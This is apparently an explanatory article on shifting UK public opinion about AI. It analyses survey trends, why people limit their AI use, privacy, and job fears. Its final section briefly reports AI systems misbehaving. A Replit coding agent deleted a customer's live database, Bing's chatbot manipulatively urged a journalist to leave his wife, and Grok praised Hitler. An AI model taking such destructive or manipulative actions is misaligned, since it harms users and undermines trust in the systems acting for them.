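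The rest of the questionnaire was different, though. In 2023 Deltapoll also asked about AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons, humans losing control of AI, and whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. If the risk-benefit question came after those, they may have inflated the 48% figure, and opinion would have moved by more than four points. The 2026 questionnaire also included some negative material, such as the list of reasons for limiting AI use, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

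People in the UK were already cautious about AI in 2023. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that 76% wanted independent experts to test powerful AI for safety, tying the UK with Singapore for the highest share among the nine countries. But the most common view in Singapore was that AI has more benefits than risks, so people can want AI tested without thinking it is harmful on balance. The risk-benefit question is therefore a better baseline for concern than the figures on testing.

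### Could the four-point rise be chance?

Two samples will usually differ a little even if opinion has not changed. A significance test compares the difference researchers found with the difference chance would typically produce.

The first step is to work out the variance for each survey, which measures how widely its result would scatter if the pollster kept drawing new samples. For a share p and a sample of n people, it is p × (1 − p) / n:

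October 2023: 0.48 × 0.52 / 1,090 = 0.000229

June 2026: 0.52 × 0.48 / 2,055 = 0.000121

These variances add up to 0.000350. The standard error of the difference is the square root of that sum, 0.0187, or about 1.9 percentage points. Dividing the four-point rise by the standard error gives a z score of about 2.1.

Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if its z is above 1.96. If opinion had not changed, chance would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about one time in 20. The rise narrowly passes this test with a z of 2.1, and chance would produce a z of at least that size about one time in 30. The 95% range for the rise's true size is 0.3 to 7.7 points.

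About two-thirds of the variance comes from the smaller 2023 sample, so even an enormous survey in 2026 would have raised z to no more than about 2.6.

This calculation leaves out the effect of weighting. If weighting increased the variance by about 19% in both surveys, z would fall to the threshold of 1.96. An increase of 50%, for example, would raise the standard error to 2.3 points and lower z to about 1.7. In the King's survey, the increase would be 28% if weighting made the results from its 2,055 respondents only as precise as an unweighted sample of 1,600.

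The percentages are also rounded. The 48% could be anything from 47.5% to 48.5%, and the 52% anything from 51.5% to 52.5%, so the rise might be as small as three points (z = 1.6) or as large as five (z = 2.7). Percentages with a decimal place would narrow this range.

The fall in "more benefits" adds little independent evidence, because anyone who moves from benefits to risks changes both figures. It is better to combine them by testing the lead of risks over benefits, which grew from 10 points to 18. If r is the share choosing risks and b is the share choosing benefits, the variance of the lead is (r + b − (r − b)²) / n. The eight-point growth then has a standard error of 3.4 points and a z of 2.3, or 1.9 if the variance is inflated by half. This result is slightly stronger than the one for risks alone, but still close to the threshold for statistical significance.

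Which side of 1.96 the result falls on matters little. Either way, the best estimate from these two surveys is a rise of four points, and a z of 1.7 is weak evidence of a rise rather than evidence that nothing changed. The test assumes no change and works out how surprising the data would then be, so a z of 2.1 does not mean there is a 97% chance that concern has grown. To judge how likely a real change is, readers also need to know what other surveys found.

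The test also can't detect a change in the kind of person who answers Deltapoll's surveys. Even if the rise is real, it is equivalent to one adult in 25 switching from benefits to risks and nobody else changing their answer.

### The ONS series

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has asked about AI since November 2023. Its risk-benefit question includes an "equal" option, so its percentages are lower than Deltapoll's, but they can be compared with one another over time. The agreement figure for August 2025 comes from the ONS's *Public opinions and social trends, Great Britain* (2025).

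| Answer | November 2023 | In between | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has more risks than benefits | 26% | 25% (August 2024) | 38% |
| Don't know whether risks or benefits are greater | 12% | 10% (August 2024) | 5% |
| Agree that AI will benefit them | 38% | 41% (August 2025) | 36% |
| Disagree that AI will benefit them | 14% | 20% (August 2025) | 27% |

The rise from 25% to 38% is far too large to be due to chance. Even if only 1,000 people had answered in August 2024 and weighting had doubled the variance in both surveys, the z-score would be nearly 6.

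Some of the increase may have come from people making up their minds, since the share answering "don't know" halved over the same period. But that accounts for at most five of the 13 points. The other eight or so must have come from a net shift away from "equal" and "more benefits".

The question about personal benefit shows a different pattern. Nearly as many people expect to benefit from AI as in 2023, but the share who disagree has almost doubled. Most of the change came from a fall in the share who neither agreed nor disagreed, from 47% to 37%. People who disagree may think AI will do nothing for them without expecting it to harm them.

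Up to August 2025, disagreement rose by six points and agreement by three, so people seem to have been moving from the middle towards both sides. After that, disagreement rose by seven more points and agreement fell by five, which might mean people who had hoped to benefit were becoming disappointed. But the ONS describes agreement as having generally stayed the same since 2023, so the five-point fall is weak evidence until another round of the survey confirms it.

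### Changes to the definition

The main weakness of the series is that ONS has changed the definition of AI that people read before answering. The 2023 version mentioned Google Bard, a chatbot that Google later renamed. ONS had removed Bard by the end of March 2024 and added self-driving vehicles by November 2024. By August 2025 it had also rewritten the opening, which now says that AI can perform human tasks "either independently or in cooperation with them".

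Removing Bard probably made little difference, and the share seeing more risks hardly changed between the first two readings. The later edits are more of a problem because both came between August 2024 and June 2026, when that share jumped. Many people are uneasy about driverless cars, and the idea of a machine acting independently could also put some people off. One extra example in a list of six and a new opening seem very unlikely to have produced a 13-point rise by themselves, but they may have added to it.

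The question about personal benefit avoids this problem because ONS used the same definition in August 2025 and June 2026. Over those ten months, the share of respondents who disagreed that AI will benefit them rose from 20% to 27%. This is the clearest evidence that UK opinion has become less favourable, although it covers less than a year and concerns people's own lives rather than AI's overall effects.

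### When did opinion change?

Two readings can't show when a rise happened. A change from 48% to 52% could reflect a slow climb, a sudden jump in the spring of 2026, or a fall followed by a bigger rise.

Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Someone who saw only the 2023 and 2026 figures would conclude that American opinion had barely moved.

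The two readings in the King's College London release can't show when AI's popularity began to fall, although the headline said that it "starts to wane". The ONS series gives better evidence of timing. The share seeing more risks was flat until August 2024, so the whole net rise happened in the next 22 months. ONS did not ask the question again until June 2026, so its data can't show whether the increase was gradual. Answers to the question about personal benefit suggest that the change has been speeding up, as disagreement rose by six points in the 21 months to August 2025, then by seven in the following ten.

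Concern about AI predates both series. The UK government's recurring survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, had already found growing pessimism about AI's impact in August 2023, two months before the King's baseline. Concern may therefore have risen in 2023, levelled off for a year and then risen again, though this account combines surveys that asked different questions.

Another pollster's results fit a recent decline in enthusiasm. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that the share of Britons who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. The share who said they were excited by such products fell by eight points in the last year, to 29%. Ipsos suggests that AI may not be living up to the hype, and only 35% of Britons felt that it had profoundly changed their daily lives in recent years. But people who are disappointed by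 AI may decide that its risks are no longer worth taking, even if they are no more afraid of those risks than before.

### Why is the ONS rise so much larger?

Since late 2023, the share seeing more risks has risen by 12 points in the ONS survey and by four points in the King's comparison. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The changes to the ONS definition might explain some of it, as might differences between the people who answer each survey.

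The "equal" option may also make the ONS question more sensitive to this kind of change. Suppose a man thought in 2023 that AI's risks were slightly greater than its benefits. He would have told ONS that they were about equal, but Deltapoll didn't offer that option, so he would have told Deltapoll that there were more risks. If he is sure by 2026 that the risks are greater, only his answer to ONS changes.

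If many people are like him, both surveys could be right. Concern would have deepened among people who already leaned towards it, while fewer people changed sides. This is a guess, and neither organisation measured how strongly people held their views. A pollster could test it by asking people who choose "more risks" whether they mean slightly more or many more, and repeating the question each year.

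### After June 2026

The upward trend seems to have continued after the King's survey. In September 2026, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, following a week of public warnings about the technology's dangers. Respondents may have been reacting partly to the news, and some of that reaction may fade. The article is also about worry, not whether people think the risks of AI are greater than the benefits, so it supports the general direction but can't be compared directly with the 48% and 52% figures.

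Ipsos (2026) reported in the same month that British anxiety about technology in general had reached record levels. Some of the growth in concern about AI could be part of that wider anxiety, or AI could be causing much of the anxiety.

General gloom about the state of the country is a less convincing explanation. Each month, ONS asks people to pick the important issues facing the UK. Between June 2024 and June 2026, the share choosing the cost of living hardly changed, and the share choosing the NHS fell from 87% to 78%. The share choosing employment, however, rose from 31% to 41% and then to 54%, around its highest level since ONS began asking in October 2022. Most of the rise in concern about AI came in the same two years. People who fear for their jobs may have become warier of AI, and fear of AI may have led some of them to choose employment, but the timing alone cannot establish either.

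## Are people in the UK using AI less?

People in the UK are probably not using AI less. More UK adults use AI than in 2024, and polls from October and November 2026 show no sign of a fall. The King's survey measured whether people deliberately limit their use, and someone who does may still use far more AI than they did a year ago.

### Who is in the 42%?

Three kinds of people could truthfully say they deliberately limit how much AI they use. Abstainers have decided to use none. Light users use some but try to keep the total down. Selective users rely on AI for some tasks and avoid it for others. For example, a solicitor might have a chatbot summarise long judgments every day but refuse to show it a client's letter.

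King's College London has not published the question, so the best guide to it is the university's statement that the 42% "deliberately limit the amount of AI they use". The word "amount" best suits light users. Abstainers could also say yes, since none is an amount, but some would feel that the question wasn't meant for them. The solicitor could answer yes or no, because she has a firm rule but may use more AI than anyone else in her office. The description could therefore fit all three. Devlin and colleagues also write about people who "limit or reject" AI tools, so they were at least interested in abstainers.

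The meaning of the 42% depends on who was asked as much as on the question's wording. The press release attributes the figure to "individuals", and Roar News applies it to the whole adult population, so Deltapoll probably asked everyone. If it asked only people who use AI, the 42% leaves out everyone who doesn't. The ONS survey suggests that about 67% of adults use AI, and 42% of that group would be about 28% of all adults.

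Selective use seems to be common. In the ONS survey, 41% of adults had used AI for work or education in the past year, 27% at home and 23% for hobbies or interests. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults about chatbots in December 2025 for the Oxford Internet Institute report *Large Language Models in the UK*. Among those who used a chatbot at least weekly, 64% very often used one for practical tasks such as writing text or looking up facts, but only 31% used one for personal and emotional support. Not all of this selectivity is deliberate, since some people may never have thought of asking a chatbot about their marriage, for example.

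### How many of the 42% use AI?

In June 2026, 33% of adults told the ONS that they had not knowingly used AI in the past 12 months. Combining that figure with the 42% from the King's survey puts limits on how many people use AI but hold back from using it more.

If every non-user also said they limit their use, non-users would account for 33 of the 42 percentage points, and only 9% of adults would be users who limit their use. If no non-users said so, the whole 42% would be users. If s is the fraction of non-users who said they limit their use, users who do so make up 42 − 33s per cent of adults. Dividing that figure by 0.67 gives the percentage of users who limit their use.

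| Non-users who count as limiting | Users who limit, as a share of adults | Users who limit, as a share of users |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9% | 13% |
| Half | 25.5% | 38% |
| None | 42% | 63% |

The same headline figure is therefore compatible with one user in eight holding back, or with nearly two in three.

The low end is unlikely because "deliberately" implies a decision, and many non-users have presumably never made one. The age pattern is also evidence against it. ONS found that 66% of people aged 70 and over had not knowingly used AI, compared with 20% of those aged 16 to 29. If all non-users counted as limiting their use, older people should be the most likely to limit it, but in the King's survey Gen Z was. The high end is also unlikely, because some people who deliberately avoid AI surely said yes.

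 A reasonable guess is that between a quarter and a half of users hold back, though neither survey can confirm it.

The calculation treats the two surveys as if they had questioned the same people. It assumes that Deltapoll asked all its respondents, that people in both surveys meant the same thing by AI, and that both samples had the same share of non-users. The last assumption is doubtful if Deltapoll used an online panel. If only 20% of its respondents were non-users, for example, the minimum would rise from 9% of adults to 22%.

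The minimum could also be lower, because many of Deltapoll's respondents may have taken AI to mean only chatbots, which is narrower than the ONS definition. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), a November release from the UK communications regulator, puts adult use of chatbots at two thirds. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the exact figure as 64% in the last six months. That leaves 36% of adults as non-users and lowers the minimum to 6%, with a sampling error of about 2.6 points either way.

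### Why can't the King's survey show a fall?

To show that use has fallen, researchers need to measure use at least twice. King's published one figure for limiting, from one long weekend.

Two people in the 42% could both deliberately limit their AI use while their combined use rises. One might have cut down from five questions a day to three, while the other went from none last year to three a day and refuses to ask more. Their combined total would have risen from five questions a day to six.

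Deltapoll could have learned more by asking people whether they use AI less than they did a year ago, although the answers would have relied on memory. Repeating the existing question in 2027 would show whether more people are limiting their use, but not whether use is falling.

Disliking AI is a separate matter. A different YouGov poll, reported in TechRadar's *It's not just you*, found that 42% of British adults would get rid of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and so on) entirely if they could. The match with the other 42% figure is a coincidence. The poll measured a wish, and some of the people who share it probably use a chatbot at work every day.

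### What has happened to use?

Half of Britons use AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published in October 2026. YouGov adds that concerns about privacy and trust do not appear to be stopping regular use. An earlier YouGov study, *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, found that 26% used AI at least weekly for personal or leisure reasons and 18% for work or study. Total weekly use would have been 44% if nobody did both, and it was probably well below that.

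Ofcom has also found a large increase in AI use. Its *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 54% of people surveyed used AI tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot. The survey covered 7,533 people aged 16 and over, through online panels and face-to-face interviews, between 29 September and 28 November 2025. The figure in the previous year's report was about three in ten, according to Turner, writing for the technology site Digit. Ofcom warns that the trend is only indicative because it changed its methods, but that change seems unlikely to explain a rise of more than 20 percentage points.

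Enock and Margetts cite NatCen's late 2024 survey, in which 40% of the public had used a large language model, and a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, in which 58% had. Their own sample is a poor guide to how many people use AI, but it is more useful for learning what users do. They recruited it through Prolific and matched it to the population on age, gender and region, but 59% of respondents had a degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good.

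The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) is the best source for answers to the same question in successive years, although its averages cover several countries. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) has figures for website traffic, which do not depend on people remembering what they used.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly use of AI (YouGov) | 44% at most | Half, October 2026 | Different questions |
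| Use of AI tools (Ofcom) | About 30% | 54%, autumn 2025 | Changed methods |
| Ever used a large language model (NatCen, then Ipsos) | 40%, 2024 | 58%, 2026 | Different pollsters |
| Weekly use of generative AI (Reuters Institute) | 18%, 2024 | 34%, 2025 | Not only the UK |
| UK visits to ChatGPT, January to August (Ofcom) | 368 million, 2024 | 1.8 billion, 2025 | Visits, not people |

All five measures rose by a lot. Each comparison has a weakness, but the weaknesses differ, so they are unlikely to have produced five large increases if use had been flat or falling.

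Comparing different surveys can wrongly suggest that AI use has fallen. Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* (2026) found that 69% of adults used AI tools in December 2025, and the ONS figure six months later was 67%. Both organisations used random samples, but they asked different questions, and chance alone could produce a two-point gap between samples of these sizes.

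How a survey defines AI can have a much bigger effect than that. In *AI skills for life and work*, a government survey of 1,189 UK adults, 73% had used AI in the past month but only 35% had used generative AI. Differing definitions may partly explain why YouGov found that half of Britons use AI weekly, while the Ipsos survey for the BBC, which was about large language models, put weekly use at 35%.

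### How can limiting and use rise together?

In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, 30 use AI in the first year, and each asks ten questions a week, for a total of 300. Only five of the 30 say they limit their use. Two years later, 60 of the 100 use AI. Half of them limit themselves to five questions a week and the other half ask 15, for a total of 600. Use has doubled, even though the number of users who limit it has risen from five to 30.

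It is quite natural for people to use a technology more and also set more limits on it as it spreads. Few people set limits on something they rarely come across. Once AI is on their phone and in their office software, they have more opportunities to use it and more reason to decide when not to.

Social media may have reached a similar point. Ofcom found that 89% of adult internet users were on at least one platform, but only 49% of social media users actively posted, shared or commented, down from 61% in 2024. The change in methods affects this comparison too. In a smaller interview study, some people told Ofcom that they set time limits on their devices, deleted apps or left their phones behind when they went out.

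Mixed feelings make the combination easier to understand, because a person who is both enthusiastic and concerned has a reason to use AI and a reason to limit it. Enock and Margetts asked about benefits and risks separately, and found that 77% of their respondents were enthusiastic about the potential benefits of chatbots and 70% were concerned about the potential risks. These add up to 147%, so at least 47% must have felt both. This supports Devlin's view that many people hold both opinions at once better than anything King's has released, although the Oxford sample was unusually educated and good with computers.

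### Do people do what they say?

Most of this evidence is self-reported, and people can overstate or understate their use of AI. Some use it without noticing, which is why the ONS asks about "knowingly" using it. According to Ofcom, about 30% of searches now show an AI overview, usually without the person having looked for one, so someone who tells a pollster they never use AI may read several overviews a week.

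Other respondents may overstate how much they limit their use of AI. Limiting it can sound sensible, like limiting alcohol or screen time, and people who intend to cut down may say they already have. To find out how often this happens, researchers could record volunteers' AI use with their permission and check whether those who say they limit it use less than similar people who don't. King's has not announced such a study.

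The traffic figures avoid both problems. ChatGPT had nearly five times as many UK visits in the first eight months of 2025 as in the same period of 2024. Growth had slowed by August 2025, when there were 252 million visits, up 156% in a year, according to TahawulTech's *AI search practices are taking off in the UK*. Visits to rival chatbots also grew, from smaller bases, rising 146% for Google's Gemini, 138% for Anthropic's Claude and 100% for Perplexity.

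However, a visit can be one quick question or an afternoon's work, and visits to chatbot websites leave out AI built into other software. The traffic figures also stop ten months before the King's survey, and the 2026 polls measure how many people use AI, not how much each person uses it. A drop this year in the number of questions the average user asks is therefore the only kind of fall that the UK evidence can't rule out, though nothing suggests it has happened.

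### Is this a boycott?

Some people have stopped using ChatGPT in protest. In May, Euronews (2026) named the "QuitGPT" group as an example of the anti-AI movements that were starting to form. The boycott surged after ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, made a military deal in February.

There seems to be no reliable count of how many people in the UK took part. A campaign's own total could overstate how many people quit, because signing a pledge is easier than closing an account, and some people who close an account come back.

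Even a large boycott would explain little of the 42%. The UK has roughly 55 million adults, so 42% is about 23 million people. Half a million UK participants would be a lot for a campaign like QuitGPT, but they would make up only about 2% of the people who limit their use.

The boycott also targets only one company, so a supporter could switch to Claude or Gemini, use as much AI as before, and might well answer no to the King's question. Most of the limiting in the King's survey seems to be more private and practical. According to Roar News, rejecting AI is not usually "a direct political act". Practical and political motives can overlap, since someone who worries about what a company does with their data may also object to its military work. But someone who avoids AI because they prefer to write their own emails is not taking part in a boycott, and may never have heard of QuitGPT.

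## Why do people hold back from AI?

The two most common reasons for limiting AI use in the King's survey were everyday ones: concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%) and a preference for carrying on with work as usual (22%). People in the UK have bigger fears about AI, including fake news and mass unemployment. Neither of these was among the top two reasons, possibly because people can't avoid them by using a chatbot less.

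### A list designed for employees

Deltapoll probably adapted its list of reasons from one by the American polling firm Gallup, which asked 23,717 US employees about AI in February 2026. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* gives two of Gallup's most common reasons as a preference to "keep doing work the way it is currently done" and concerns about "data privacy, security and compliance". The release from King's College London uses almost the same words for both, though it doesn't mention Gallup. The words "work" and "compliance" are odd in a survey of the general public, since many adults don't have a job and "compliance" means following the rules that the law or an employer imposes.

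Gallup's results give some idea of what else people in the King's survey could choose. They cover employees who have AI tools available at work but rarely or never use them.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Data privacy, security and compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

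The news agency UNB reported two more reasons from the same poll. About a quarter of the non-users had tried AI and found it unhelpful, and roughly 20% felt they lacked the skills to use it properly. Roar News lists nearly the same two reasons in its article on the King's survey, which makes it more likely that Deltapoll used a version of Gallup's list.

If it did, the 22% is harder to interpret. In another King's survey this spring, only about 61% of respondents were workers. If Deltapoll showed the list to all adults, with a similar share of workers, and only workers chose the answer about work, 22% of all adults would be about 36% of workers. If it showed the list only to people who limit their use of AI, the 22% would be about 9% of adults.

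Privacy ranked above habit as a reason for holding back in the King's survey. Gallup found the same order among infrequent users of AI, but not among non-users. This would fit if the King's group consisted largely of people who use some AI, although a ranking from American workplaces is weak evidence about British adults.

People often have good reason to keep working as they did before. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, told reporters that she uses AI for simple tasks and avoids it for work she is already confident doing, such as preparing presentations. Someone who can write a good presentation in an hour gains little from a draft that takes 40 minutes to check and correct.

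A list for employees also leaves out people who don't care about AI. *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported on a February survey of 5,119 US adults, about half of whom never used chatbots. Among those non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, compared with 54% for worry about their personal information, 45% for distrust of the chatbots' accuracy, and 3% for fear of being judged.

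These percentages are much higher than the 29% and 22% partly because the researchers asked about each reason separately. A person who ticks one or two reasons on a list may well agree with five when asked about each in turn. So the American figures are a better guide to which reasons matter than to how many British people hold them.

### Is it a lack of skill?

Devlin and colleagues write that rejecting AI is "not simply" due to a lack of skills, while the press release flatly denies that it is due to a lack of skills. Evidence from other surveys supports the more cautious wording.

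Besides the 20% in Gallup's poll, Gottfried and colleagues found that 29% of American non-users said not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason they didn't use them, and another 26% said it was a minor one. In the UK, Turner reports that 25% of people in the Tony Blair Institute's 2025 survey said being unsure how to use AI tools was a barrier. Skills therefore seem to matter to a sizeable minority, but less than privacy, trust and lack of interest.

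For comparison, in a survey published in July, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) asked adults who were offline, or wanted to be online more, what kept them off the internet. The most common answer, at 39%, was a lack of skills or knowledge. Training courses are an obvious response to that, but they would do less for someone who can already use a chatbot and doesn't want to tell it about private matters such as a divorce.

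Even so, surveys may understate how many people hold back because they lack skills. Someone who types a vague request and gets a vague answer may tell the pollster that AI doesn't help with his work, without suspecting that a better request would have produced a better answer. Surveys can also overstate the number. Someone with no interest in AI has had no reason to learn how to use it, and can truthfully say that she doesn't know how, but lessons wouldn't change her mind. About two-thirds of the American non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 40% said they were not at all likely to.

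Confidence is not widespread in the UK either. The government survey *AI skills for life and work* found that only 28% of the public felt confident in their ability to use AI tools in daily life. The research ended in March 2025, and the figure has probably risen since, because many more people have started using chatbots.

### What happens to text typed into a chatbot?

Suppose a woman pastes a letter from her hospital into a chatbot and asks what it means. Most chatbots run on computers that the AI company owns or rents, not on the user's phone or laptop, so her text travels over the internet to those computers. The model processes it there and sends back an answer.

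The company then usually keeps the conversation, which is why she can reopen it next week. As long as a copy exists, other people might see it. Staff or contractors may read some conversations to check for misuse or to rate the quality of the answers. A hacker could steal the conversations, or a court could order the company to hand them over. Software faults can also expose them. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations.

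The company may also use conversations to train later models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it predicts text better. It does not store the hospital letter where another user could look it up, but researchers have shown that models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, especially passages that appear many times. A model is unlikely to reproduce one letter among billions of documents, though the woman has no easy way to check.

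Settings can reduce these risks. By late 2025, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all let ordinary users keep their conversations out of training. The companies still stored these conversations for a time, and deleting a conversation did not necessarily erase every copy at once. Companies often revise these terms, so a person who checked the settings a year ago may need to check again.

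The three companies generally didn't train on conversations from workplace accounts unless the customer agreed, and an employer can negotiate how long the provider keeps them. These terms protect the employer's secrets better than the employee's, because the employer may be able to read what its staff type. A worker who wants advice about a difficult manager might be wiser to use a personal account.

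The advice is the reverse for client records. If a human resources officer pastes a colleague's sick note into a personal chatbot account, the employer loses control of medical information it has a legal duty to protect. In 2023, Samsung restricted its staff's use of chatbots after engineers put confidential source code into ChatGPT.

The 29% therefore includes at least three groups. Some people don't want a company to have their personal information, some fear that criminals will get their data, and some are following a workplace rule they may disagree with. Better privacy settings could win over the first group but wouldn't help the third unless their employer changed the rule. A pollster could separate the groups by offering three answers instead of one.

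People are also less comfortable with businesses using data than with the public sector doing so, and businesses make all the main chatbots. DSIT found that 75% of adults were comfortable with the public sector using data to uncover patterns and trends, compared with 54% for businesses. The survey had 30,698 respondents from randomly chosen addresses, so the 21-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

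### Doubts about the answers

The same government survey found that 74% of adults were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate, although 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months. Inaccuracy is a good reason to hold back, because the person who relies on a wrong answer usually bears the consequences.

Some of this concern comes from experience. In the spring, King's College London asked workers and students about their own use of AI, as part of a separate study of AI and jobs. The university's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that 65% of workers who use AI had come across problems with its output. Factual errors were the most common problem, at 31%, and 19% had found made-up sources, quotations or statistics. Among workers who use AI, 47% also said it had made no real difference to how well they do their job. Workers who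 have to check every answer and see no improvement in their work have little reason to use AI more.

Other people worry about what AI does to their own minds. In the same study, 27% thought AI had harmed their ability to think for themselves, while 60% thought it had harmed other people's. The gap suggests that people underestimate the harm to themselves or overestimate the harm to others. The 27% matter more for explaining why people hold back, because someone who notices harm to their own thinking can use AI less, as a student might if she found she could no longer start an essay without a chatbot.

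Accuracy also ranks near the top in American research. *The real reasons why some people choose not to use artificial intelligence* describes a two-stage study at Brigham Young University. Researchers first asked people to describe times they had chosen not to use generative AI, then used the answers to write scenarios for a second group to rate. The quality of the output was the top concern, followed by ethics, the risk to private data and the loss of human contact. This method has an advantage over Deltapoll's because participants supplied the reasons themselves instead of choosing from a list written for offices.

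The published reasons in the Gallup and King's surveys do not include loss of human contact. But someone could trust a chatbot's spelling and its privacy settings and still want to write his own letter to a grieving friend.

Turner writes that lack of trust was the most common barrier in the Tony Blair Institute's survey, at 38%, ahead of privacy and data security at 32% and ethics at 28%. Privacy came first in the King's survey, but the two surveys offered different options, and a person who distrusts AI companies might choose "trust" in one and "privacy" in the other.

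### What people fear most

In June, ONS asked adults how AI could negatively affect their lives. Far more people named harms than gave any reason for limiting their use of AI in the King's survey. Only 7% thought AI could have no negative impact on them. The table also gives a rough judgement, not a survey result, of whether a person could avoid each harm by using less AI. The jobs figure comes from *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* (2026), a response to the ONS results by the Work Foundation, a think tank at Lancaster University.

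| Possible harm | Share naming it | Would using less AI help? |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to tell whether news or information is fake | 81% | Hardly |
| Use of personal data without consent | 77% | Partly |
| Greater chance of experiencing cybercrime | 63% | Slightly |
| Own job at risk | About 33% | No |

A man who never opens a chatbot will still see fake videos in his news feed, and a fraudster can still clone his daughter's voice. He misses the benefits of AI but still faces most of the risk. He might even be easier to fool if using AI would have taught him to recognise fakes.

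People who avoid chatbots protect only some of their personal data. They keep their conversations private, but they can't stop their bank from running AI on their transactions or an AI company from collecting photographs they posted years ago.

Only a minority of people who fear AI using their data without consent limit their use of it for that reason. ONS found that 77% of adults thought AI could use their data this way. In Deltapoll's survey, between about 12% and 29% of adults limit their use because of privacy, security or compliance, depending on which respondents Deltapoll asked for their reasons. Even if all of them share the fear, they are between about one in six and three in eight of the people who have it.

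The ONS question was also easy to say yes to, because it asked what AI could do. A respondent might tick cybercrime without ever worrying about it. The 81% figure shows that most respondents recognise the problem of fake information, but not how much it troubles them.

People also worry about their data outside AI. Which?'s *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI* reports that 72% of consumers worry about the security of data they share and 71% about how businesses collect and use it. The consumer group found that some unworried people take precautions or trust institutions, while others are apathetic or resigned. A resigned person may dislike what companies do with data as much as anyone in the 29%, but see no point in holding back.

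### Fear for jobs

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the King's jobs survey, reports results from four samples. Between 16 and 29 April 2026, the pollster Opinium questioned 2,000 members of the public, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 senior decision-makers in businesses with more than ten employees. The results for workers come from 1,215 people within the public sample.

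| Group | Worried about the economic impact of AI job losses | Expect widespread unemployment | Expect as many or more jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 69% | 57% | 17% |
| Young people | 69% | 56% | 22% |
| University students | 68% | 55% | 33% |
| Workers | 69% | 54% | 21% |
| Employers | 63% | 37% | 49% |

Employers worry almost as much as everyone else but are far more hopeful about the outcome. The survey included 506 employers, giving a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so sampling error doesn't explain the 20-point gap between employers and the public on unemployment. Employers can see what AI does inside their own organisations, and 86% of them said it had raised productivity. They also have more to gain from AI than their staff do, which may make them more optimistic.

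Of the respondents, 57% said that AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment. The only other prediction on offer was that AI will create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, so neither answer fitted people who expect a modest net loss of jobs. Presumably some of them chose widespread unemployment as the closer answer, and others were among the 26% who didn't know. As with the risk-benefit question, a middle option would probably have lowered the 57%.

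People are less worried about their own jobs. King's College London found that 38% of workers worried that AI would replace their job, while 55% did not. Graduates were more worried (45%) than non-graduates (34%).

In the study, 22% of UK employers, and 29% of large organisations, said they had already made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of AI. This is the study's most direct UK evidence on whether people are right to worry about their jobs, but it doesn't measure how many jobs have gone. A firm that left one post empty counts the same as one that dismissed a thousand people. Managers may also attribute cuts to AI because it looks better than admitting that sales are poor.

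Much of the 22% probably reflects slower hiring rather than redundancies. The Work Foundation found that only 12% of employers had made redundancies for any reason in the past year, although the two surveys may have covered different kinds of employer.

Vacancies for beginners have fallen. King's College London cites two job sites: Adzuna, which reported in June 2025 that entry-level roles were down 32% since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and Indeed, which reported a 33% fall in advertised graduate jobs in one year. But interest rates also rose sharply in 2023, and the government raised employers' National Insurance contributions in April 2025. Both gave firms reasons to hire fewer people. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to compare jobs that AI can do with similar jobs that it can't, over the same period.

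Bouke Klein Teeselink, a lecturer at King's College London who studies AI and the UK labour market, says the public's concerns about fewer job openings and fewer entry-level roles echo his findings. King's also says its research shows an early impact on the job market. The Work Foundation calls the wider evidence "inconclusive" on whether AI is currently driving unemployment. These positions are compatible, because AI can reduce hiring in some occupations without visibly affecting national unemployment. The evidence supports concern about first jobs in offices more strongly than it supports the widespread unemployment that most of the public expects.

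It is less clear that fear for jobs makes people use AI less. The University of Exeter's *Research shows stark social divides in AI use in the workplace* reports that people who don't use generative AI are more likely to see it as a threat to their jobs, while frequent users are more likely to see an opportunity. Fear could be keeping non-users away. But frequent users may also have seen enough of AI's mistakes to stop worrying, and people in jobs where AI is useful may differ from the rest in other ways.

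The King's jobs survey also found that 48% of the public would rather avoid technologies based on AI. Only 26% disagreed that they will use AI in the future, so at least 22% would rather avoid AI but did not rule out using it.

### Chatbots and agents that misbehave

When Deltapoll did its interviews in mid-June, there had already been several well-known cases of AI systems going "rogue", as dpa put it in August. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sent a New York Times journalist messages declaring love for him and urging him to leave his wife. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted praise of Hitler. That month, a coding agent from Replit also deleted a customer's live database. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending emails or changing files, as well as produce text.

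An agent's mistakes can do more immediate damage than a chatbot's. If a chatbot recommends the wrong train, the user can still notice before paying, but an agent with access to her bank card may already have bought the ticket.

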